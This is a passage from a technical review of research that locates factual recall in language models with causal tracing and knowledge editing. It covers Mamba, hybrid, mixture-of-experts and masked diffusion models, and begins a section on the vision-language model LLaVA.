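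The convolution could also explain some of the apparent difference from GPT-2, because Endy and colleagues left it intact. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the words "in", "the" and "city" are within three tokens of "of", so information from them can reach it through the convolution even when the state-space route is blocked. This leak is less of a problem for the subject, where blocking had a large effect anyway.

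In Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, preventing the last token from using its own input in the final layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, regardless of how likely the answer had been before. Endy and colleagues found this surprising and left it to later work. The result remains unexplained, but an intervention with this effect is probably doing more than removing information.

### The left-to-right bottleneck hypothesis

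Sen Sharma and colleagues speculated that the early site arises because models read from left to right. A model can't recognize the Space Needle until it has read the whole name, and recognizing it immediately is useful because the next words could concern any of its properties. The end of the subject would then be a bottleneck in any autoregressive model, whatever its components, and they expected future architectures to show similar locality.

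Mamba is better evidence for this hypothesis than another transformer would be, because it moves information between tokens differently. But the argument explains only why recall can't begin before the end of the name. A model could still carry the name forward and look up the city only after reading "is in the city of". The hypothesis also assumes that early recognition is useful enough for training to favour it, and comparing two trained models doesn't test that.

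A clear counterexample would be a left-to-right model that recalls facts well but shows no early site near the end of the subject, even when tested with a method sensitive enough to find one. The known exceptions are milder. When Choe and colleagues used one-token subjects, the effect also rose at the next word. GPT-2 XL's reliance on "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric" contradicts a strict last-token rule, but not the idea that recall happens where the subject becomes clear, since the first word nearly identifies the company. Names that become clear only later would make a better test. If recall depends on recognizing the subject, it should shift towards "statistician" in a sentence that begins "Michael Jordan, the Berkeley statistician".

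*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early site in models that don't process text from left to right, so left-to-right processing can't be the site's only cause.

### Hybrid models

Many newer models combine recurrent layers with attention. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, three out of four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent memory, in place of standard attention, and only four of the 40 layers in IBM's Granite-4.0-H use attention. Unlike Mamba, these models also have MLP layers. They would be well suited to testing the bottleneck hypothesis, but most work on them has studied facts supplied in the prompt.

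In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had hybrid models process two contexts, each with its own small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a particular language. They then gave the model the attention memory from one context and the recurrent memory from the other. In at least 99% of cases, the answer's content came from the context that supplied the attention memory, and its language from the one that supplied the recurrent memory. So attention performs the exact lookup in these hybrids, while pure Mamba has to do it without attention.

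The recurrent layers still play a part in the lookup. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs and asked for one value. They replaced the last-token output of one block of three recurrent layers with the output from a prompt that asked about a different key. The model then answered the other prompt's question in 99% of cases, so the recurrent layers had determined what attention looked for.

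Zeng and colleagues also found that removing the first recurrent layer reduced accuracy on this task to 5% or less in all the models they studied. Venkatesh had found a similar collapse after removing attention from the first layer of two Qwen2.5 models, but the first layer of Qwen3.5 has no standard attention to remove. In the 9B model, replacing the whole first block of three recurrent layers with a linear function applied to each token separately kept accuracy at 100%. This supports the view that such early layers prepare tokens for the rest of the network rather than store facts.

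The model probably processes facts in a prompt differently from facts stored in its weights. When Zeng and colleagues kept only the first 24 of the 32 layers, the model retained 94% of its normalized accuracy on the dictionary task but only 47% on six benchmarks of general knowledge and common sense. Those benchmarks also require reasoning, so the lower figure doesn't show that the last eight layers store facts.

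Removing whole classes of layers does not locate facts any more precisely. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed either the recurrent or the attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, fell from 48.9% to 25.0% without the recurrent layers and to 21.4% without the attention layers. But across five benchmarks, removing the same number of randomly chosen layers lowered performance about as much.

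*L31H14+* (2026), a small independent project by Muskula Rahul, tested stored facts such as the chemical symbol for silver. Disabling six selected heads in Qwen3.5-4B reduced the margin between the right answer and a plausible wrong one by 57% on 109 pairs of prompts, just short of the threshold Rahul had set in advance. All six heads are in layers 19 to 31, counting from 0. If the 4B model orders its layers as the 9B model does, five of the heads are in standard attention layers, which would fit a late site where attention retrieves the answer. Tracing the same facts at the last subject token, with the recurrent, attention and MLP outputs restored separately, would show whether hybrid models also have the early site.

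## Mixture-of-experts models: Qwen3 and Mixtral

A mixture-of-experts model keeps the attention layers of an ordinary transformer but replaces each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have far more weights with little extra computation. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as dominant among today's leading models. If MLP layers hold facts, tracing such a model might narrow a fact's location from a whole layer to one expert.

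Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, tried this in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B. In Qwen3, a single expert accounted for about half of the effect of the layer they studied. In Mixtral, the expert they selected did worse than the others in its layer.

### How routing complicates tracing

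Each layer has a router, which holds one vector eₙ for every expert n. If u is the state of a token entering the layer, the expert's score is sₙ = u · eₙ. Only the experts with the highest scores run. With S for this set and Eₙ(u) for the output of expert n:

gₙ = exp(sₙ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), summing over the experts j in S

layer output = Σₙ gₙ Eₙ(u), summing over the experts n in S

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and uses two per token. Experts 1 and 2 run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Noise on the subject changes u, and the scores might become 1, 0, 2 and −1, so experts 3 and 1 run instead. Restoring the layer's clean output then brings back expert 2's contribution, removes expert 3's and returns expert 1 to its original weight and input, all at once. An improved answer doesn't show which of these changes was responsible.

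### Restoring one expert's contribution

Lu and colleagues used prompts from COUNTERFACT, such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". Each prompt has a true answer ("Virginia") and a false one, the foil ("Milan"). They measured the difference between the two answers' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

Δ = logit(true answer) − logit(foil)

This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so adding 1 to Δ makes the true answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the foil.

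They then added noise to the subject, as in ordinary causal tracing. They kept only prompts with one-token answers, a clean Δ of at least 1, and a drop of at least 0.5 under noise, which left 256 prompts for each model. They used 128 prompts (the discovery cases) to choose a layer and an expert, and the other 128 (the validation cases) to test that choice. They needed separate prompts for the test because the best of several thousand experts would probably seem effective by chance on the prompts used to find it.

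To choose the layer, they restored the output of one mixture-of-experts layer at a time, at the final token only. They measured the indirect effect in logits and called it the rescue:

rescue = Δ(patched) − Δ(noisy)

For a single expert e, they defined its contribution as the change in the layer's output when they suppressed it:

c(e) = layer output − layer output without e

They kept the router's choices and weights fixed, so no replacement expert was selected and the remaining experts' weights did not increase. An expert's contribution is therefore its weighted output, or zero if the router did not select it. In the noisy run, they added the difference between the expert's clean and noisy contributions to the layer's output.

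They considered only experts that were active in at least 64 of the discovery cases, and picked the one with the highest average rescue. This avoids choosing an expert that did well on one or two prompts. Finally, they compared it with other experts that were active in the same layer for the same prompt:

specificity = rescue by the selected expert − average rescue by the other active experts

For this average, they sampled three other experts per prompt in Qwen3 and one in Mixtral. The validation results were:

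| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 32 |
| Experts per layer (active per token) | 128 (8) | 8 (2) |
| Selected layer | 44 | 19 |
| Rescue by the whole layer | +0.901 | +0.457 |
| Selected expert | 69 | 6 |
| Rescue by that expert | +0.463 | +0.099 |
| Specificity | +0.400 | −0.175 |

### Expert 69 in Qwen3

Lu and colleagues repeated the selection with each combination of five prompt splits and five thresholds for how often an expert had to be active, and selected expert 69 all 25 times.

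Expert 69 kept an advantage over the active expert closest to it in router weight, with a specificity of +0.459. Scaling the two patches to equal size reduced this to +0.188, so size accounts for much of the advantage but not all of it. The patch's effect also depended on the fact, since using expert 69's contribution from a different prompt gave a rescue of −0.032. Most of the correct patch's effect came from raising the true answer's logit (by 0.394) rather than lowering the foil's (by 0.069).

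But restoring expert 69 only partly rescues the answer. It supplied 51.4% of the layer's average effect and was the most helpful active expert in only 53 of the 115 cases where Lu and colleagues could rank them. In a repeat of the experiment, noise lowered Δ by about 5.7 on average, so restoring all of layer 44 repaired only roughly 16% of the loss, and expert 69 about 8%. It's therefore unsurprising that patching expert 69 never made the true answer the model's first choice. The prompts also weren't selected so that the clean model would rank the true answer first. It only had to prefer the true answer to the foil.

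The effect also varied by relation. Average rescue was above 1 for countries, headquarters and work locations, but only 0.018 for genres and 0.042 for athletes' playing positions. Each of these relations had only five to seven prompts, so the exact values are unreliable. Still, expert 69 may be useful mainly for facts about places, which are common in COUNTERFACT.

### The routed pair in Mixtral

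Mixtral uses two experts per token, so when expert 6 is active, the control is the other active expert. Expert 6 was inactive in the clean run in 45 of the 128 validation cases, and these cases produced most of its negative specificity. In the 83 cases where it was active, its specificity was −0.081. In a larger sample with looser filters, it was −0.124, with a confidence interval that just included zero. The safest reading is that expert 6 has no special role across facts in general, not that it is worse than the other active expert.

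Restoring both experts from the clean run gave a rescue of +0.461, almost exactly the effect of the whole layer. This only checks that the contributions add up. To test whether this particular pair mattered, Lu and colleagues compared it with eight random pairs from the same layer, and its rescue was 0.303 higher on average.

That comparison is easier to pass than it looks, because patching an expert that is inactive in both runs has no effect, and most random pairs include at least one such expert. If the same two experts are active in both runs, 15 of the 27 alternative pairs have no effect, and the other 12 each include only one active expert. The clean pair would then outperform the alternatives on average whenever its combined rescue was positive.

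A second comparison avoids this problem by using only experts that were active in the clean or the noisy run. In the 70 cases with more than two such experts, the clean pair beat the average alternative by 0.176. This is reasonable evidence that the router's original choice matters, but it doesn't show that the two experts interact or that the clean pair beats every alternative.

A fact in Mixtral could still depend mainly on one expert, as long as different facts depend on different experts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran Mixtral with only the highest-scoring expert for each token. The right answer was among the model's top ten candidates 86% of the time, compared with 90% when it used two experts as normal. Lu and colleagues' search would miss this kind of localization because they looked for one expert that helped with many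 facts. In their results, expert 6's specificity was +0.206 for native languages and +0.179 for occupations, but −0.562 for genres.

### A result about the late site

Lu and colleagues patched only the final token of the prompt, so layer 44 of Qwen3 and layer 19 of Mixtral belong to the late site, where the model produces its answer. Neither layer can be compared with the early site in GPT-2 XL or with the early attention effects in dense Qwen models. An expert in layer 44 may strengthen an answer that attention has already moved from the subject, so the layer's position, over 90% of the way up the network, doesn't mean that Qwen3 recalls facts later than GPT does.

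Finding the early site would require the same procedure at the last subject token, with the attention layers traced as well.

The difference between the two models is also hard to explain. A single expert had more effect in Qwen3, which uses eight per token, than in Mixtral, which uses two, although using more experts might be expected to dilute the effect of each. Lu and colleagues suggest that dividing a layer into 128 experts may allow each to have a narrower role. They also mention differences in training data and in how training balances the load between experts. They note that the models differ in architecture, routing, tokenizer, training and the prompts that passed the filters, so comparing only these two can't isolate the cause. They did not trace a dense model for comparison.

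Mixtral and its dense relative Mistral-7B, both studied by Li and colleagues, are the closest thing to a matched pair. The study scored each neuron by how much its output raised the log-probability of the answer. The gains from the MLP or expert layers were almost identical, totalling 6.79 in one model and 6.74 in the other, and in both they peaked about 83% of the way through the network. Li and colleagues suggest that the models' initialization may explain the similarity. The score measures a neuron's direct effect on the answer, which favours late layers, so this result, too, is evidence about the late site. But it suggests that splitting MLP layers into experts need not change which layers matter.

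### Experts for individual facts

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, searched for experts tied to one fact without adding noise. They asked the same question in up to 42 languages and looked for experts the model used more when it answered correctly than when it failed. They excluded experts that were prominent across many questions and subtracted each expert's average use in each language. They tested an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and the larger GLM-4.5-Air.

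They then disabled the selected experts, an average of 17 per question in Qwen3 and 20 in GLM, out of about 6,000 in each model. This table shows the share of previously correct answers that became wrong:

| Experts disabled | Qwen3 | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for this question | 35.5% | 48.0% |
| Selected for a different question | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| Chosen at random | 4.4% | 5.0% |

The gap between the first two rows is good evidence that the experts are specific to a question. In the layers that Bandarkar and colleagues searched, the experts were spread fairly evenly in Qwen3 and slightly concentrated in the later layers in GLM, rather than grouped at a single early site. However, the method averaged expert use over all tokens, including the model's answer, so some of the experts may help to write the words "Homo habilis" rather than recall which species first made stone tools.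 Bandarkar and colleagues say they can't tell whether the experts store a fact or support some other step in retrieving it.

This search could not have found expert 69, which is in layer 44, because it excluded the first and last six layers of Qwen3. Its filter against widely used experts would probably also have removed expert 69, which was active in 112 of Lu and colleagues' 128 discovery cases. The two studies looked for different things, and Qwen3 may well have both.

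The method also works only for facts that a model knows in some languages but not others. Disabling experts was much less effective when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages, so models may have more ways to recall well-known facts.

### How replaceable experts are

Other experiments suggest that many experts are easy to replace. *UniPool* (2026) assigned tokens to random experts in one layer from the deeper half of a model. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points in three models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. These were general tasks, though, rather than tests of recall.

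How replaceable experts are also depends on the layer. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes removing up to seven of the eight active experts in one layer of OLMoE, a small open model with 16 layers. In the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven reduced the probability of the correct next token by less than about 8% on average. In layer 15, the last one, the reduction was about 35%. If OLMoE has an early site, a single expert's contribution there may be hard to detect. But these averages cover ordinary text, and the last token of a subject's name could be an exception.

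Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same laboratory. They measured how often the right answer was among the top ten candidates. Masking the most important 1% of MLP neurons lowered this rate by 35% in OLMoE and 96% in OLMo. Masking the ten most important attention heads lowered it by 9% in OLMoE and 50% in OLMo, even though ten heads are a larger share of OLMoE's 256 than of OLMo's 1,024.

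They conclude that the mixture-of-experts design spreads knowledge more widely. This is possible, but OLMoE also trained on twice as much text, with a different mix of sources, and has half as many layers. Li and colleagues' results show that robustness also varies between mixture-of-experts models. Blocking the ten experts most involved in recalling capital cities reduced Qwen1.5-MoE's score from 0.71 to 0.40 and OLMoE's from 1.00 to 0.76. For the languages of countries, OLMoE lost more. The paper's abstract gives OLMoE's loss as 76%, which is apparently the remaining score rather than the drop.

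### Editing without choosing an expert

Editing an expert in one layer of a mixture-of-experts model creates a problem that dense models don't have: it changes the input to later routers, which may then select different experts, even for unrelated prompts. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) limited this by restricting each expert's update to directions that a large sample of other prompts hardly uses. With this restriction, the experts selected before and after editing overlapped by 87% to 90% in later layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with about 73% without it.

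They edited layers 3 to 7, far below layer 44. After 1,000 edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 99.3% of tests, and in 94.1% with rephrased prompts. Early layers are therefore good places to edit Qwen3, as in GPT-J. However, the researchers did not choose these layers by tracing the model, and successful edits in GPT-J were poor evidence of where a fact was stored. In GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open mixture-of-experts model, edits worked in 95.9% of direct tests but only 44.1% of rephrased ones. Rewording might send a prompt to experts that the edit barely changed, but that doesn't explain why Qwen3 did so much better.

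Maksimov and colleagues updated all the experts in a layer together, using patterns that their weights have in common. This was up to six times faster than Gu and colleagues' method but gave slightly worse results in most tests. When they solved for the experts' updates without these shared patterns, success with rephrased prompts in Qwen3 fell from 82.6% to 69.7%. Neither method requires knowing which expert holds a fact. The benefit of shared patterns suggests that experts in the same layer are less separate than the term "expert" implies.

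## Masked diffusion models and their autoregressive counterparts

A masked diffusion model has the same attention and MLP layers as an ordinary transformer, but each token can attend to the tokens on both sides of it, and the model learns to fill in hidden tokens rather than predict the next one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, by Haewon Park and Yohan Jo, compared five of these models with similar autoregressive ones. The early site was in nearly the same place in both kinds of model, but edits made there often failed in the diffusion models when the new answer was longer than one token.

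### Training and generation

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, introduced LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. For each training text, they drew a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1 and replaced each token with a mask token with probability t. LLaDA then had to predict all the hidden tokens at once. With x₀ for the original text and x_t for the masked version, the loss is:

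loss = −E[ (1/t) Σᵢ log p(x₀ⁱ | x_t) ], summing over the hidden positions i

The factor 1/t gives light and heavy masking equal weight. In a text of 100 tokens, a masking rate t of 0.25 hides 25 tokens on average and a rate of 0.75 hides 75. Dividing by t gives both cases a total weight of 100. Nie and colleagues point out that this loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, so training with it produces a model that can generate text as well as fill gaps.

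To generate an answer, the model starts with a row of mask tokens after the prompt and predicts all of them. It keeps the highest-confidence predictions, masks the others again, and repeats the process until no masks remain. A one-token answer such as "Seattle" needs only one pass.

From the first layer, the token "Space" in "The Space Needle is in the city of" can therefore attend to "Need", "le" and the words after the name, whereas in GPT it can attend only to "The" and itself.

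### The matched pairs

| Autoregressive model | Diffusion model | Starting point of the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-8B | From scratch |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B | Qwen2.5 weights |
| LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-1.5-8B | LLaDA-8B, with further alignment training |
| LLaMA-2-7B | DiffuLLaMA-7B | LLaMA-2 weights |
| GPT-2 Medium | DiffuGPT-m | GPT-2 Medium weights |

The first two pairs are the main ones. LLaMA-3 and LLaDA both have 32 layers and about 8 billion parameters, but they differ in training data and architecture as well as in reading direction. LLaDA trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and LLaMA-3 on 15 trillion. LLaDA also has narrower MLP layers and uses standard multi-head attention, while LLaMA-3 uses grouped-query attention.

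Qwen2.5 and Dream are a closer match. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) took the design and weights of Qwen2.5-7B and trained the model on another 580 billion tokens with a masked diffusion objective.

### The early site in all four main models

Park and Jo started from 1,209 facts and kept those that each model answered correctly. They added noise to the subject, as in standard causal tracing, and restored MLP or attention outputs in ten-layer windows. For the diffusion models, they put eight mask tokens after the prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first mask in a single forward pass.

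All four models had an early site at the last subject token in early-to-middle layers, and most of its effect came from MLP outputs. They also had a late site at the answer position, where most of the effect came from attention. Knocking out MLP layers at the last subject token in LLaDA and Dream ranked the layers almost the same way as tracing did, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. The early MLP layers are therefore necessary for recall in these models, as well as able to restore it.

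However, the early site was weaker and more diffuse in the diffusion models. Confidence might have explained this, since the effect was generally stronger for facts that a model was surer of, so Park and Jo compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities. This table shows the peak normalized effect at the early site for three of their nine probability ranges:

| Probability of the right answer in the clean run | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
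|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 76% | 19% | 66% | 41% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

Across all nine ranges, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA-3's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

Part of the gap may come from restoring only one token. In a diffusion model, "Space" and "Need" can also carry information about the whole name, and that information is still noisy after the experimenter restores "le". Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, restored all the subject tokens in LLaDA together and recovered about 70% to 90% of the lost probability throughout most of the network. They masked the subject rather than adding noise, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast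 fits the idea that the information is spread across several tokens.

By contrast, Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *TimeROME-DLM* that the early MLP site disappears in LLaDA and that the strongest effects are in the full hidden states at layers 8 to 19, early in unmasking. But their map averages over only eight facts, all from fictitious biographies, and they restored one layer at a single unmasking step. Restoring a single MLP layer does very little even in GPT, so a weak MLP effect here is poor evidence against an early site.

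### Early attention in Qwen and Dream

In Qwen2.5 and Dream, attention in the early layers also had a secondary effect. The MLP effect was the main one in this trace of Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Choe and colleagues had concluded that early attention matters more than MLP layers in Qwen models. The trace used at least 676 facts, compared with Choe and colleagues' 100. It supports the more moderate view that both attention and MLP layers contribute.

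Dream still had the attention effect after long training with bidirectional attention, so the effect doesn't depend on processing text from left to right. Dream probably inherited it from Qwen.

It may not be unique to the Qwen family, though. When Guo and colleagues masked the subject and restored only the output of the first attention layer in LLaDA, they recovered 24% of the lost probability. No single MLP layer recovered more than about 3%. Restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 (counting from 0) together recovered 78%, and also restoring the first attention layer raised this to 94%. Whether early attention stands out in a model evidently depends on the type of damage, the number of tokens restored and the width of the window.

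### Relation words in the subject's state

Guo and colleagues then tested what the first attention layer adds to the subject tokens. They recalculated its output while letting the subject tokens attend to only one group of tokens at a time. Attending only to the relation words preserved 84% of the layer's effect, while attending only to the subject's own tokens preserved 21%. They concluded that this layer mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's state, and that the early MLP layers then use this mixture to look up the fact.

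This would be an important difference from GPT, where "Space Needle" has the same state whether the words after it are about its city or its architect. But the 84% figure is hard to interpret. The words "is in the city of" are identical in the clean and masked runs, so in the first layer their content carries no information about which subject is missing. That information could come only from how the clean subject tokens divide their attention among those words.

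A second experiment is more convincing. Guo and colleagues used the hidden states of entities as search queries to find the right text among four about the same entity. When they removed what the relation words had contributed in the first layer, the search still identified the entity every time but chose among the four texts no better than chance. The subject's state therefore contains information about the relation, but this experiment tested search rather than the recall of stored facts.

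### Editing at the early site

To test where edits work best, Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to diffusion models by appending one mask token to the prompt for each token of the new answer. They inserted 500 counterfactual facts at a time. In LLaDA and Dream, edits succeeded most often at the last subject token, fairly often at the first, and much less often after the subject. For LLaDA-1.5, the success rates were 95% at the last subject token, 68% at the first, and 41% at the token after the subject.

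With layers numbered from 0, the best four-layer windows for editing were 1–4 in LLaMA-3, 4–7 in both LLaDA and Dream, and 7–10 in Qwen2.5. Tracing predicted editing success well in LLaDA, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits continued to work in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. The Dream result agrees with what Hase and colleagues found in GPT-J.

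With the best layers, the new answer appeared in 91% of tests in LLaDA and 97% in Dream, compared with 99% in LLaMA-3 and 100% in Qwen2.5. But almost all of these answers were a single token, which hid a serious problem.

### Why longer answers fail

Park and Jo next used KAMEL, a dataset with answers of many lengths, and tested 200 facts at each length from one to four tokens. Both models in a pair received the same facts. For four-token answers, edits still succeeded 89% of the time in LLaMA-3 and 95% in Qwen2.5, but only 27% in LLaDA and 34% in Dream.

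Suppose an editor wants to change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", which is two tokens. In an autoregressive model, MEMIT searches for a value at "Messi" that makes "Inter" likely after the prompt and "Miami" likely after the prompt plus "Inter". The model predicts the two tokens from these same contexts when it generates the answer.

In the diffusion version, the search uses an input with both answer tokens masked and makes "Inter" likely in the first position and "Miami" in the second. When the model generates text, its first pass has this same input. If it keeps "Inter" and masks the second position again, the next pass has one visible answer token and one mask, a case the search never included. Because attention runs in both directions, the visible "Inter" can also change the state at "Messi", where the edit acts. The model might then finish with "Milan", even though its first pass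 predicted "Miami".

To confirm this cause, Park and Jo took edits where LLaDA predicted every answer token correctly while all of them were masked, then revealed the correct first token. This made at least one of the remaining predictions wrong in 33% of two-token cases and 53% of four-token cases. Because the revealed token was always correct, an earlier mistake can't explain these failures. Most failed generations also contained part of the new answer. For example, when the target was "trance", which consists of "tr" and "ance", the model produced "dance" in one case and "trit" in another.

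Their correction includes partly revealed answers in the search. For an answer with tokens t₁ to t_N, each step of the search reveals a random set R of them and looks for the change δ that minimizes:

−Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | prompt, revealed tokens in R), summing over the tokens i that are still masked

The first step always masks the entire answer. After that, the number of revealed tokens is equally likely to be anything from 0 to N − 1. For "Inter Miami", on average, half of the later steps mask both tokens, a quarter reveal only "Inter", and a quarter reveal only "Miami". The edited layers and the rule for changing the weights stay the same.

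| Tokens in the answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | – | 100% | 97% | – |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 87% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 76% | 97% | 47% | 90% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 34% | 80% |

In LLaDA, the corrected search also ran for four times as many steps as the original. When Park and Jo gave the original method the same number of steps, its success with four-token answers rose from 27% to 39%. The partly revealed answers therefore account for most of the improvement, the rise from 39% to 73%. Park and Jo don't report this control for Dream, where they doubled the number of steps and allowed larger changes, so the cause of Dream's improvement is less certain.

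Edits still often failed on rephrased prompts. With four-token answers, the correction raised success on these prompts from 14% to 36% in LLaDA and from 20% to 60% in Dream. Guo and colleagues argue that the relation's wording is part of the subject's state. If so, an edit made with one wording may not take full effect with another. They tested this by hiding parts of the relation while preparing the edit. On a different set of facts, their method raised success with rephrased prompts from 54% to 68% in LLaDA and from 72% to 99% in Dream.

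The failures with longer answers come from how the edit was prepared. They are not evidence that facts are stored elsewhere, because the correction recovered most of the lost performance without changing where the edit was made.

### Testing the bottleneck hypothesis

In their work on Mamba, Sen Sharma and colleagues suggested that the early site arises because an autoregressive model can't recognize a name until it has read the name's last token. LLaDA is a good test of this idea because it doesn't have this limit and was never trained as a left-to-right model. Neither Park and Jo nor Guo and colleagues discuss the hypothesis, so applying their results to it is an inference beyond what either paper claims.

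In LLaDA, the causal tracing effect peaked at the last subject token, and edits worked best there too. If reading direction alone made that token special, "le" should matter no more than "Space" in "Space Needle". Reading from left to right is therefore not necessary for the last subject token to be the main site. Finding an early site somewhere in the subject is not informative in itself, because causal tracing damages only the subject tokens and so leaves hardly anything to repair at other positions in the lowest layers.

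The results are still consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which left-to-right reading concentrates recall at a position that models would favour anyway. LLaDA's peak was much lower than LLaMA-3's. Guo and colleagues also argue that causal attention forces editors of autoregressive models to use the last subject token, whereas editors of diffusion models can choose which token to use. In their held-out test on LLaDA, edits at the first subject token succeeded 97.5% of the time with the original prompt, almost as often as edits at the last (98.2%). The last token did clearly better only with rephrased prompts (82.1% compared with 67.6%).

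It is unclear why LLaDA favours the last token. The last word of a name may often be the most distinctive, as with surnames, or its position next to the relation may be useful. Either could favour the last token even in a model that attends in both directions.

The hypothesis also assumes that the model identifies the subject before it processes the question. In LLaDA, the question is available from the start, and information about it reaches the subject's state in the first layer. An early site at the same position may therefore serve a somewhat different function. When Guo and colleagues reversed the task by showing LLaDA the object and masking the subject, the early site moved to the object. For example, if the landmark's name were masked in a sentence ending "is in the city of Seattle", the site would be at "Seattle". The site evidently forms at whichever entity serves as the clue, whether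 or not it is the grammatical subject.

Dream is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because its training started from Qwen, a model already trained to predict text from left to right. Ye and colleagues kept Qwen's setup, in which the state at each position predicts the token at the next position, and they chose the learning rate partly to avoid destroying left-to-right knowledge. Dream's early site could therefore be left over from Qwen.

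The same objection applies to DiffuLLaMA and DiffuGPT-m, which also began as autoregressive models. DiffuGPT-m's tracing effect peaked at the first subject token, while that of its parent, GPT-2 Medium, peaked at the last. Changing the reading direction may have made the site less fixed in this case, but edits to DiffuGPT-m still worked best at the last subject token (91%, compared with 62% at the first).

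Since LLaDA-1.5 is a further-trained LLaDA, the case against the strict hypothesis rests on one model trained from scratch. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, and tracing it would provide a second case. Two models that Nie and colleagues trained while developing LLaDA may offer an even better comparison. One is a diffusion model and the other is autoregressive, but both have about 1.5 billion parameters and the same architecture and training data. Tracing each subject token separately in these two models would show how much of the difference comes from the way they learned to predict text.

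## LLaVA with images and LLaMA with text on the same questions

In all the models so far, the prompt named the subject of the fact in words. A vision-language model can also answer from a photograph. Given a photo of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?", it should reply "Seattle", although the question doesn't name the building. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) traced such questions in LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and then traced the same questions as text in LLaMA, the language model that LLaVA builds on.

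The researchers concluded that LLaVA recalls facts from much earlier layers than LLaMA does. But the difference they found is about three layers, and much of it may come from how they corrupted the prompt.

### From a picture to 576 tokens

LLaVA has three parts. An image encoder called CLIP divides the picture into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and produces a vector for each patch. A projection layer converts each vector to the size of a word embedding, which gives 576 visual tokens. The language model receives these tokens, followed by the tokens of the question, and processes the whole sequence as it would process text. For an image x and a question y:

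output = g(p(f(x)), e(y))

Here f is the encoder, p the projection layer, e the ordinary word embedding and g the language model. In the 7B version of LLaVA, g has 32 layers and comes from Vicuna, a LLaMA model further trained on conversations.

In the language model, each token can attend only to earlier tokens. The picture comes before the question, so the token "building" can attend to the visual tokens, but they can't attend to it.

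Basu and colleagues describe each question by its constraints, the conditions that a correct answer must satisfy. A visual constraint is a phrase that refers to something in the picture, and a textual constraint narrows the answer without referring to the picture. For example, a question about a photograph of Christopher Nolan might ask for a film that "this director" made in 2006. The visual constraint is "this director" and the textual constraint is "2006".

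The visual constraint replaces the subject's name, so its last token is the closest equivalent of the last subject token. The two are not exactly equivalent because the token "le" in "Space Needle" completes a name given in the text, whereas "building" could refer to any building until the model has used information from the picture.

The questions form a dataset called VQA-Constraints, which has three sources:

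- About 5,000 questions come from OK-VQA, an existing set of general-knowledge questions about photographs, such as "What fruits come from these trees?"
- Another 1,500 show a film director and ask for a film by "this director".
- The last 1,200 are facts from the original GPT tracing work, with a phrase such as "this building" in place of the name and a photograph from a web search.

Basu and colleagues report a total of 9,700 questions with a single visual constraint. The three parts add up to about 7,700, and Basu and colleagues don't explain the difference. A separate set of 650 questions has both kinds of constraint.

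### Why they replaced noise with a swap

Basu and colleagues first tried standard causal tracing. They added noise to the visual tokens and to the words of the visual constraint, then restored MLP or attention outputs in windows of ten layers. None of these restorations recovered the answer. They think the noise damaged too much of the input. A name in a text prompt usually has fewer than five tokens, but here they added noise to nearly 580, so restoring one left the rest damaged.

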